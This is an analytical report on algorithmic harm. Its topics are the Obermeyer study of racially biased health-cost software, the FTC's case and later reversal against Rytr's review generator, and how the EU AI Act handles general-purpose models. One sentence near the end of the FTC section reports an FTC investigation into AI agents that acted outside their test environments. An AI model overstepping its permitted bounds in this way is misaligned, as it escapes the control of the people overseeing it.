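The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions. Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Judging by earlier medical research, the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30 percent difference in mortality.

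The researchers simulated how selection for the program would change without this gap. They swapped White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The swaps moved only Black patients above the threshold. If a hospital ranked everyone by illness, some sicker White patients would move up too, so the second figure is not the share of Black patients that a corrected program would select, though people often quote it that way.

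### From unequal care to unequal scores

The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer inpatient surgeries and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The software predicted these lower costs accurately and therefore gave Black patients lower scores.

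Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain the lower spending. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Race can also affect spending directly, through discrimination or distrust of doctors. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) use the case to argue that developers need models of what causes the patterns in their data. Low costs can mean good health or poor access to treatment, and a program that learns only correlations cannot tell these apart. A developer can stop using cost as a measure of need without knowing exactly why access is poor. But changing what the software predicts would leave the unequal spending in place.

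### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has 80 patients in two equal groups, A and B. In each group, ten patients have three chronic conditions, ten have four, ten have five and ten have six. The clinic spends $2,000 per condition on patients in group A and $1,500 per condition on patients in group B.

| Chronic conditions | Annual cost, group A | Annual cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
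| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

A care program has 40 places. If the clinic ranks patients by number of conditions, it takes everyone with five or six, which is 20 people from group A and 20 from group B. If it ranks them by cost, it takes 30 people from group A and 10 from group B. Ten people in group A with four conditions get places that would otherwise go to ten people in group B with five.

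Suppose software predicts every one of these costs perfectly. Checking its predictions against actual costs would reveal no error, yet among patients with a predicted cost of $6,000, those in group A have three conditions and those in group B have four. Adding each patient's group to the software's inputs would not help, since its cost predictions are already perfect.

Obermeyer and colleagues used a test called calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. In symbols, a score *R* passes for an outcome *Y* if

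E[*Y* | *R*, group A] = E[*Y* | *R*, group B].

In the example, patients cost $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,500 per condition in group B. If patients with the same score have the same average cost in both groups, those in group B must have more conditions on average, because less is spent on each one. No score can pass the test for both cost and health while spending per condition differs between the groups.

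### Why the software looked fair

With the real software, Black and White patients with similar scores had roughly similar costs in the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who had defined the harm as inaccurate cost prediction would have found little wrong.

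Other common measures of fairness lead to still other conclusions. Kusner and Loftus describe "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving out data such as race, and "demographic parity", which means treating the same share of each group favourably.

| Measure | Question | Answer for this software |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Did it leave out race? | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Did it select the same share of each group? | No, it selected Black patients about 1.6 times as often |
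| Calibration for cost | Did patients with the same score have the same costs? | Roughly |
| Calibration for health | Were patients with the same score equally ill? | No, Black patients were sicker |

The algorithm did not satisfy demographic parity, since Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. Here the White rate was about 63 percent of the Black rate, so the rule would have suggested that White patients were disadvantaged. But the rule does not account for how sick patients are, and Black patients in the sample were much sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

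The choice between these measures depends on what the program is for. Its stated goal was to help people with complex health needs, which favours comparing health. The program was also meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims could use the same predictions without making this mistake, because it needs to know cost.

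A patient whose hospital reserves places for people with the greatest needs can reasonably expect to be judged by need. Measured against that expectation, a sicker patient who loses a place to a healthier one has suffered a setback. The hospital might still object that it harmed nobody and only failed to benefit the patients it passed over, since none of them would have had extra care without the program. That objection takes having no program as the baseline, instead of the selection by need that patients could reasonably expect.

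### Changing the target

The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, in the same way and without using race. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then looked at the patients each model placed in its top 3 percent.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
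|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. These patients accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs. The program is meant to save money and does so mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital would give up little by switching.

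Doctors had the final say on many patients but did not make up for the software's error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

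### What made this harm manageable, and what remained uncertain

It was possible in this case to meet all three of Howell's conditions, which are that someone can define a harm, detect it and design an instrument against it. The software had one purpose and fed into one decision, so it was clear what a wrong score would do to a patient. The hospital knew which patients the software had scored and had their medical records, so researchers could compare the scores with a more direct measure of need. The correction was also easy to try because it changed only what the software predicted.

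The researchers tested the correction in an experiment with one manufacturer. At the time of the study, the manufacturer had not yet put the correction into use, but the researchers were working with the company to change that. They acknowledged that other developers might be less cooperative.

The researchers also had to use proxies for health. A chronic condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses, the true gap in health was wider than measured. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but a doctor still has to order the tests.

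Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify the patients who would benefit most, because some very sick people may gain less from an extra nurse than people with fewer conditions. The study measured who qualified for help, but did not estimate how much sicker people became because they missed out. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee that the choice of target had caused "untold harm". The evidence for unequal access to care is strong, but how much health people lost as a result is unknown.

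### The same mistake in other health software

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same problem in a nationally representative US survey and in models trained on it to predict high spending. Simple corrections reduced the problem significantly. In a later guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues distinguished software that predicts the right thing badly for some groups from software aimed at the wrong target. They had found wrong targets "far more common", as quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021).

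Predicting diagnoses instead of costs can repeat the mistake. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) explains that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes will underestimate the risk for people who see doctors less often, even if it predicts the diagnoses well. One solution is to train the model on the results of a blood test that everyone in the dataset has taken.

Good medical care can also make a model's target misleading. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated some patients as low-risk even though doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. They had survived because of that care, so a hospital that trusted the score might have sent such patients home. The model should have predicted each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same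 care, but no hospital record contains that information. The error is therefore harder to correct than the one in the care management software, where the records already contained a better target.

The choice of inputs can also cause problems. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application for 30-day hospital readmission models* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which have little to do with strokes but identify people who use a lot of health care. The checklist includes a separate question for developers about whether their target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. Such checks still depend on judgement, since *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing software that hospitals are already using.

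### Unequal outcomes in US law

US lawyers distinguish intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral has worse effects on one group, regardless of intent. The care management software fits the description of disparate impact. It did not use race, and its developer had an ordinary business reason for predicting cost.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Federal agencies' regulations long extended this to disparate impact, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2001 only the agencies, not individuals, have been able to enforce that part of the regulations. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations that December,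 and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same in July 2026. LeadingAge (2026), an association of providers of services for older people, concludes that people with disparate-impact claims are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to avoid investigations. The National Health Law Program, which advocates for patients, objected to the Justice Department's earlier rule because disparate-impact protections had let communities challenge unequal access to care without proving intent to discriminate. HHS's concern about decisions by race is weak in a case like this one, because the researchers needed data on race to find the problem but the corrected software did not use it.

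HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. A gap like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found would deprive patients of the same care whether or not anyone intended to discriminate, but it would be weak evidence of intent because the choice to predict cost explains it.

The HHS change applies only to Title VI, and LeadingAge notes that the Fair Housing Act still recognises disparate impact. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators in September 2025 to close all pending disparate-impact charges. That directive covers the agency's own investigations and does not change the employment discrimination statute.

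Another federal rule covers tools that support decisions about patients, including who is eligible for certain care. HHS issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, and health providers had to comply by May 2025. A court has since struck down part of the wider regulation, but HHS (2026) said in June that the regulation's core protections remain in effect. The rule's text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024), requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

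This duty to identify tools depends on the software's inputs, but the care management software was faulty because it predicted cost instead of need. A hospital would have had to identify that software because it used age and sex. Software that predicted cost from diagnoses and past spending alone could make the same mistake without triggering the duty.

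## A writing tool that could produce fake reviews

The hospital software's scores fed directly into decisions about patients. A writing tool affects people less directly, because a fake review can mislead a shopper only after someone posts it. Rytr, an online writing assistant built on generative AI, had a feature for writing testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of giving its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. The FTC banned Rytr from offering such a service that December, then lifted the ban on December 22, 2025, without citing new evidence about the tool. The commissioners who lifted it thought the original complaint had left out essential steps between the tool and the harm.

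### The case against Rytr

Rytr's service had 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts and story plots, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. One of them, available from April 2021, was "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a tone and a level of creativity, typed in a few words and received up to three versions of a review. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month.

The FTC objected that the tool made up details. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool wrote a review as a dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. When a user entered "this roofing contractor" and "roof damage repair", the review praised the contractor for handling the insurance paperwork. The FTC concluded that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted them.

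According to Rytr's records, some subscribers also produced reviews in bulk. Since the feature began, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One subscriber generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A third, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands for a business of the same name.

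The FTC inferred that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Shoppers would then waste money on products they would otherwise have avoided, and honest businesses would lose sales to dishonest ones. The implied baseline is a market where reviews describe real customers' experiences.

Three commissioners voted for the complaint, and Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted against it. Rytr, which had already withdrawn the feature, settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of December 16, 2024 prohibited Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews. The final vote was again 3–2.

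### Supplying the means of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC accused Rytr of both. To prove deception, the FTC normally has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their choices. It does not have to show that anyone was misled. But Rytr had not told shoppers anything, so the FTC relied on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that gives others the means to mislead the public is itself liable.

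In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) traced the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The court held it liable anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

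When the commission lifted the ban, the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* described three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

1. A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.
2. A supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
3. A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break Section 5.

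The order found that Rytr fitted none of them. On the first, the complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might have used the tool to create deceptive marketing material, not that Rytr itself had created any. This is debatable, since Rytr's software wrote the text, including details nobody had given it. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, answered that users chose the tone, whether the review was favourable, and whether to change or post it.

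On the second point, a customer could use the tool to draft an honest review and correct any mistakes before posting it. The order overstates the complaint when it says the complaint acknowledged this use. The cited paragraph says only that the tool produced realistic reviews quickly and with little effort, and elsewhere the complaint denies that the feature had any significant legitimate use. Still, the honest use is easy to imagine, and the FTC had offered no evidence that it was rare.

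The third situation is the closest to Rytr's. Ferguson compared the case with two Supreme Court decisions on copyright. In the first, Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy television programmes illegally, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses. In the second, the makers of file-sharing software were liable because they distributed it to promote infringement. Ferguson concluded that supplying a product with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks Section 5 only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, about the unlawful use. Without that requirement, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law.

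The comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil does not invent a satisfied customer and its manufacturer cannot see how much each buyer writes. Rytr had records of how many reviews its subscribers generated and what they were about. Even Holyoak accepted, in a footnote, that some of the bulk output seemed "likely to have been fake if used". But the FTC's complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, what subscribers did with the reviews. The FTC could have filed a narrower complaint, arguing that 83,000 reviews from one account gave Rytr reason to know how they were being used, and asking that it limit or close such accounts. Instead, the FTC treated the whole feature as unlawful, and the dissenters had the better argument on that claim.

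### The unfairness test

The FTC's second claim did not depend on who had made a false statement. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

For the first condition, the FTC predicted a "glut of fake reviews". Holyoak replied that the agency had no evidence that anyone had posted even one, and that it assumed users would post the tool's drafts without correcting them. The statute covers likely as well as actual injury, so the lack of an example does not by itself defeat the claim, but the FTC did need some reason to think posting was likely. The bulk accounts provide one, since few people would generate tens of thousands of reviews with no plan to use them, but they are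 little evidence of what someone who generated two or three would do.

The second condition was the least controversial. The FTC said shoppers could not tell the tool's reviews from real ones, and neither the dissents nor the 2025 order disputed this.

The two sides were furthest apart on benefits. According to the complaint, "an unlimited number of false reviews" had no benefits, but this assumes the reviews were false. Holyoak pointed out that a drafting aid saves time and that readers benefit from honest reviews customers would not otherwise have written. She also saw some value in the made-up details. A dog owner who reads in a draft that the shampoo reduces shedding may remember that the dog has been shedding more, and write that instead. This is plausible for a careful user, but a hurried one might leave the false detail in.

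The result depends partly on whether one counts users or reviews. Suppose 20,000 people, besides the 24 heaviest subscribers, each used the tool to write three honest reviews. More than 99 percent of users would be honest, but they would have produced only 60,000 of at least 300,000 reviews. If the heavy subscribers' reviews were all fake, at least 80 percent of the output would be fake. The complaint didn't give the total number of users or reviews, so nobody can calculate the real shares from it.

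These numbers also affect the choice of remedy. A ban on the feature would stop all 20,000 honest users in order to stop 24 dishonest ones, while a monthly limit of, say, 50 reviews per account would hardly affect the honest users. In comments on the settlement, a coalition that included the Consumer Federation of America wanted companies to restrict what their tools produce when a prompt is clearly meant to break the law (Consumer Federation of America, *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case*, 2024). That would be difficult with Rytr's feature, because an honest customer and a fraudster could both type the same prompt, such as "dog shampoo".

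### Where the causal chain breaks

| Step in the alleged pathway | Support in the complaint | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The tool adds details the user did not supply | Sample reviews | A detail may happen to be true, or the user may correct it |
| Some subscribers generate reviews in bulk | Rytr's records | None for the volume, but it does not reveal what they did next |
| Subscribers post false reviews | An inference from the volume and the realistic style | No example of a posted review |
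| Shoppers believe the reviews and buy worse products | A general account of how people use reviews | No identified purchase or loss |

The FTC's argument holds for the first two steps but fails at the third, where the complaint moves from what the tool could produce to what people did with it. The dissenters' argument is strong on that step but weaker as a defence of the accounts that generated the most reviews. They showed that the tool had honest uses but didn't identify one that would explain 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month.

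The complaint also did not address what the heaviest users would have done without Rytr. They might have paid people to write reviews or used a different AI system, and if they would have posted just as many fakes that way, shoppers were no worse off because of Rytr. But if Rytr let them post ten times as many, most of the fakes were a result of it.

### What evidence would have settled it

The most useful test would have been to trace generated reviews to published ones. Investigators could have taken a random sample of reviews from the bulk accounts and searched for the same or similar wording on shopping and review sites. They could have started with the 13 cities where, according to the complaint, one subscriber's garage door companies operated. For each match, they could have asked the site who posted the review and checked whether that person had ever been a customer.

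A few dozen matches from people who had bought nothing would have supplied the missing step. Finding none would have been harder to interpret. If investigators searched for 300 randomly chosen reviews and found none online, they could be 95 percent confident that subscribers had posted fewer than about 1 percent of all the generated reviews, provided the search reliably found posted ones. But 1 percent of 240,000 is still 2,400 fake reviews, and a search would miss any that users had reworded or a site had already deleted.

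Rytr's internal messages and customer support records could have shown whether its staff knew how the bulk accounts used the tool. Interviews with a sample of ordinary users could have shown how many were real customers and how many corrected the drafts. To measure the injury, researchers could have shown shoppers the same products with and without the generated reviews and compared their choices.

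### The legal reasons and the policy reason

The 2025 order opens with its political background. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in January 2025, and that July the White House published its AI Action Plan, with instructions for the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Lifting Rytr's ban was the FTC's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency appears to have reopened and cancelled a final settlement on its own initiative only once or twice before in two decades.

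Ferguson and Holyoak made most of the legal argument in September 2024, before the plan, when they were in the minority. By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the vote to lift the ban was 2–0, as the FTC reported. The plan therefore explains why the FTC returned to the case, but the legal argument has to be judged separately, because a White House plan could not make Rytr's conduct legal if it did break the law.

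The order does not measure how much the ban held back innovation. In its reasoning, the ban was an undue burden because there was no violation to correct, so the policy conclusion depends on the legal one. Holyoak had raised a separate concern, that other companies watch settlements and may drop useful products for fear of being next. That could happen, but neither she nor the order named a company that had done so.

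The order also concludes more than its reasoning supports. It shows that the complaint left out important facts, then states that Rytr's services "did not violate Section 5". These omissions do not prove that subscribers posted nothing or that Rytr suspected nothing. No court ruled on either position, because Rytr agreed to both the ban and its removal.

### What the FTC has done since

The FTC still acts against people who post fake reviews. On the day it lifted Rytr's ban, it warned ten companies about possible violations of its Consumer Review Rule, as Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) describes. In May 2026, after a referral from the FTC, the Justice Department joined Illinois in suing a home repair business. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the government alleges that the business had no technicians, that its owner posted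 positive reviews with the help of employees and relatives, and that the business and its owner also bought fake reviews. The Rytr complaint did not allege that anyone had posted fake reviews. Acting against whoever posts the reviews spares honest users of a writing tool, but investigators have to find each offender separately.

The FTC has continued to use the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine. In May 2026 it accused Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of selling an AI service that supposedly targeted advertisements by listening to conversations through people's devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists. The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with supplying Cox with misleading marketing material, the first situation on the 2025 list. All three settled, for $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final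 in August.

A lawsuit outside AI extends the doctrine further. The FTC and four states allege that the World Professional Association for Transgender Health used its treatment guidelines to give clinicians the means to make false claims to parents. The allegation also formally resembles supplying misleading marketing material, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC and 4 States Target Transgender Care Organization Alleging False Advertising* calls using advertising law against clinical guidelines novel. The association says its guidelines are evidence-based, and a court had blocked the FTC's earlier investigation of it.

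In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that is harder to reconcile with its position on Rytr. Under the proposal, an AI developer is probably deceiving customers if it deliberately steers a system's answers towards goals they would not expect, without clearly telling them. Inaccurate answers alone would not count, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, which is much the same objection Ferguson made to the Rytr complaint. The two situations differ somewhat, because a policy statement accuses nobody in particular and this one concerns what developers lead their own customers to believe. But the FTC would still need such evidence to bring a convincing case under the policy.

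The FTC has also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Capelouto and Gold reported in September (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). The investigation reportedly covers incidents in which AI agents acted outside their test environments (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Ferguson said that month that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. His view is consistent with the Rytr dissent, which held the person who posts a fake review responsible. A developer running its own agents is using the tool itself, so its position is that of Rytr's subscribers rather than Rytr's.

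## The EU AI Act and models with no single intended purpose

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by the purpose for which a company offers them, so it is hard to apply to a large language model offered for almost any purpose. People use the same model to practise French, rank job applicants or ask about a blood test. It can also write reviews without a dedicated feature like the one at the centre of the FTC's case against Rytr.

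The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on them during negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. As a result, the Act regulates systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### Defining harm by intended purpose

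The Act defines risk in the usual way, but the original list of 68 definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, does not define harm. Lawmakers instead listed the uses in which they expected harm and tied most of them to a system's intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses the system professionally.

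The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the four levels into which the Act sorts AI systems. The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight before they go on sale. Chatbots and some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which the Commission estimated, when it drafted the Act, would be 85 percent of the total.

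A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Employment* guidance illustrates the list's entry on recruitment with software that ranks candidates for a recruiter. This software is high-risk because a low ranking could shut out women or people with disabilities. Software that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is not high-risk, even though it may affect who gets the job, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice. Narrow tasks, such as sorting incoming CVs into a searchable database, are also exempt.

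This comes close to a theory of harm. The victim is a job applicant, the interest is access to work, and the pathway runs from the ranking to the shortlist. The entry gives no baseline, so the provider must decide whether to compare the software with a human recruiter or with selection purely on merit. Still, a company that sells ranking software knows which decision the software affects and can test it on realistic applications. An inspector can learn what to test from the company's brochure.

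### When the purpose is open

A general-purpose system has no single intended purpose. If its purpose is defined as "assistance", none of the high-risk uses in Annex III applies, although recruiters may use it to rank thousands of people. If its purpose is defined as everything it can do, it is high-risk in many areas, and its developer must manage the risks of its use in hiring, grading and police work without knowing who will use it for any of them. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that intended purpose and risk level are harder to determine for general-purpose systems and for agents.

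In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They contain over 130 pages of examples and suggest that the Commission intends to apply the category broadly, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. A provider could rebut that presumption only by excluding those uses clearly and consistently in all its documents, and a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

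The presumption would stop a company from advertising its chatbot to recruiters while disclaiming responsibility for its use in recruitment. But it also rewards a developer for writing thorough exclusions, which do not change what the model can do or what recruiters ask it to do.

Those exclusions also matter under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which sets out who is responsible when a system passes from one business to another. A business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A small firm that ranks applicants with an ordinary chatbot, against the developer's instructions, could therefore take on all of a provider's duties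 without the information it needs to fulfil them.

The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will give. That should work for a software company that openly buys a model for recruitment, but it is harder to see how it would help a firm whose supplier has forbidden that use.

### One model in three uses

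Suppose a developer offers one model both through its own chatbot and to other companies that build products on it.

A company builds a language-learning app on a general-purpose AI model, and adults use it in their free time. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance treats such an app as outside the high-risk category, because it leads to no qualification and no school requires it. The company then sells schools a version that reports each pupil's strengths, weaknesses and marks after every unit, and teachers use the reports when deciding final grades. That version is high-risk. Both versions use the same model, and the model's developer may not know that the school version exists.

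**Hiring.** The chatbot is not a high-risk system when an applicant uses it to improve a CV, but a tool that a software company builds on the same model to rank applicants for employment agencies is. The software company is the tool's provider and can test it before selling it, but each agency knows who applied, what the job required and whom it rejected. To check for unequal treatment, the agency may need data on applicants' ethnicity, just as the study of the hospital software needed data on race. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows deployers such as these agencies to use such sensitive data for this purpose when strictly necessary. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so.

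Suppose a company builds software on a general-purpose model to suggest diagnoses to doctors, and the software suggests a wrong one. EU law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis. Most diagnostic software needs an outside assessment, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A patient who types the same symptoms into the model developer's own chatbot could get the same wrong diagnosis, but the chatbot is not a medical device if the developer has not offered it for diagnosis. The patient is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use from that term.

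| Use | Who knows the context | Main duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| An adult practises a language | The learner | The app's provider discloses that it is an AI |
| A school bases grades on the app's reports | The school | The app's provider meets the high-risk requirements |
| An applicant improves a CV | The applicant | The chatbot's provider discloses that it is an AI |
| An agency ranks applicants | The agency | The tool's provider meets the high-risk requirements, and the agency oversees its use |
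| A doctor uses diagnostic software | The doctor | The software's provider meets medical device and high-risk requirements |
| A patient asks the chatbot for a diagnosis | The patient | The chatbot's provider discloses that it is an AI |

Intended purpose works well for the ranking tool and the diagnostic software, where a business has chosen the use and can learn about its setting. It works worst for the patient, since two people could suffer the same injury from the same wrong answer and the Act would protect them differently because companies had described their products differently.

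### Systemic risk

The rules for general-purpose models do not depend on intended purpose. A provider of such a model must document it and give information to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. In the Act, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
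- It has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning from the model to the products that companies build on it and the people who use them.

A model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Because testing for this is difficult, *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has reached this level if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes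 to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would put it over, at 1.2 × 10^25.

The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will (recital to the Act, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's site). The provider may contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

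The Act uses training computation as a proxy for a model's capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. A company can calculate the amount of computation before training ends, so the threshold gives early notice. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less computation, and a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary.

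The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model could lose its high-impact status when a competitor releases something better, without becoming any safer. A developer could also reasonably read the Act as either including or excluding biased hiring as a systemic risk. The Act's *Recital 110*, which explains what lawmakers had in mind, lists harmful bias among the sources of systemic risk, and one biased model could spread through hundreds of recruitment tools. But much simpler software can also discriminate, so it is doubtful that the risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

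"Systemic risk" also has other established meanings. In finance, it usually means the risk that one institution's failure could bring down others. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "systemic risks" for effects on jobs and human autonomy. It classifies weapons and cyberattacks under misuse, and loss of control under malfunction. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether a risk is systemic, so naming the specific harm is more useful to anyone trying to prevent it.

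### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, names harms. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out a process that a developer must complete before releasing one.

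1. **Identify the risks.** The developer considers what the model could do and draws up a list of possible systemic risks. The list must include four that the Code names, one of which is cyber offence.
2. **Build scenarios.** The developer describes how each risk could lead to harm. In one scenario, criminals with little technical skill use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, lock patient records and demand a ransom.
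3. **Estimate.** The developer gathers evidence on how likely and how severe the harm is. It might test whether the model can find such flaws, study past attacks and ask security experts. The estimate may be a number, a range or a category such as "high".
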